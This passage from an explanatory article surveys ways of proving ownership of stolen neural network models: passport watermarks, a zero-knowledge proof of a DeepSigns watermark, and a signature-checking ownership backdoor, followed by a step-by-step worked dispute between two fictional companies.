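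Xu and colleagues gave attackers a genuine passport and 30% of the training data. The attackers made new passports that reproduced every bit of the code, but the hashes of those passports matched only about half of the bits, as expected by chance. The court still has to know whose secret key it is, because whoever holds the key can produce a matching certificate for any passport.

With the protection, training takes 3.4 to 3.7 times as long and answering takes about 1.3 times as long. It also requires access to the suspect model's layers, which Alder does not have while Birch offers only a text interface. The code survived fine-tuning and transfer learning well, but the tests did not include reordering the hidden units, which would scramble a code that depends on their positions.

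### Proving a match without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof could convince a judge that a watermark is present without revealing it, so the owner could use the same secrets again. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) provides such a proof for DeepSigns, which stores bits in a hidden layer's average activations. The proof shows that running trigger inputs through the suspect model and converting the activations to bits with a secret matrix gives the watermark, up to a permitted share of wrong bits. The model's weights and that share are public, while the trigger inputs, matrix and watermark stay private.

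They tested two small image classifiers, each with a 32-bit watermark in its first hidden layer.

| Cost | Fully connected network for digits | Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Data the checker needs from the setup | 16 MB | 35 kB |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

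Anyone can check the finished proof, so the owner has to make it only once for each suspect model. But a proof for a language model would need much more computing resources. The digit network has about 670,000 weights, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in a 7-billion-weight model, and the proof covers the calculation only through the first hidden layer. Even so, Sheybani and colleagues had to calculate part of that layer beforehand because the computer ran out of memory.

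A more basic problem is that the design assumes the accuser is honest. The matrix is private, so an accuser who has read the suspect's weights could choose inputs, calculate the activations and then construct a matrix that turns them into any message. The proof would be valid. To prevent this, the proof should also show that the private values match a commitment the owner published before the suspect model appeared.

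### A signature checker beside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attach a signature check to the model itself. A separate program runs beside the network and examines each request. For an input x with signature s, the combined system returns

- the owner's chosen label, if s is a valid signature for x
- f_θ(x), the network's normal answer, otherwise.

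Only the owner can sign inputs, so nobody else can produce new triggers for that checker. An auditor can test a suspect service with signed inputs from the owner. In the experiments, all 100 pictures of handwritten digits got their chosen labels when the signatures were valid. Without valid signatures, 14% got those labels on CIFAR-10 and none did on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not change.

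Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any amount of fine-tuning, provided the checker stays in place. The mark survives because the checker does not use the trained weights θ.

A thief with the complete system could almost certainly remove the checker, because it is a separate component and the network works just as well without it. A trained watermark is harder to remove, since the thief has to erase it without damaging the model. Ngo and colleagues prove that outsiders who can only send queries cannot detect the checker, but a thief can read the code. They leave hiding the checker from someone who can read the code to future work, and note that the known method for doing so applies only to one special kind of model. A thief who stole only the weights file might not have the checker at all.

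A host could also keep the checker and block the signatures. In a related experiment, Ngo and colleagues hid the signature in a picture's pixels, and a single wrong pixel made the check fail. A service that resizes or compresses incoming pictures could therefore make the check fail by accident.

Distillation also avoids the checker, because the student model learns from the network's ordinary answers. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate. The method would mainly catch someone who deploys the whole stolen package without examining it.

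### One dispute from start to finish

Alder could combine these tools with the planted questions described earlier, but it would have to complete the first two steps before a leak.

1. **Commitment.** Before anyone outside the training team can reach the weights, Alder writes four groups of 100 questions. For each question it lists three unusual but sensible answers. It publishes a separate commitment to each group, along with a rule that more than 60 matches out of 100 count as evidence. A public source of random numbers then picks one answer per question, and Alder trains those answers into the model.
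2. **Signed release.** Alder signs the finished model and records the signature in a public log, without publishing the weights. This prevents Alder from later presenting a different file as the original.
3. **Query test.** When Birch launches its service, an independent tester opens an ordinary account, sends the first group of questions and keeps a dated record of the replies. Suppose 71 match. By the formula given for Perinucleus, an unrelated model would do this with probability of at most about 2 in a trillion. A result of 35 would not clear Birch, which could have erased the pairs or filtered the replies.
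4. **Neutral verifier.** Alder opens the first commitment to a verifier, who checks the dates, the random draw and the signed file. The verifier confirms that Alder's original model gives the planted answers and that several independent models do not, then repeats the test on Birch's service with the second group. If the results hold, Alder can ask a court for Birch's weights and have the verifier compare the hidden units.

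Shao and colleagues consider a neutral verifier necessary but note that the law has no mature provisions for one. Alder and Birch would therefore have to agree on a verifier, or a court would have to appoint one. Birch could still defend itself with a licence or an older commitment of its own.
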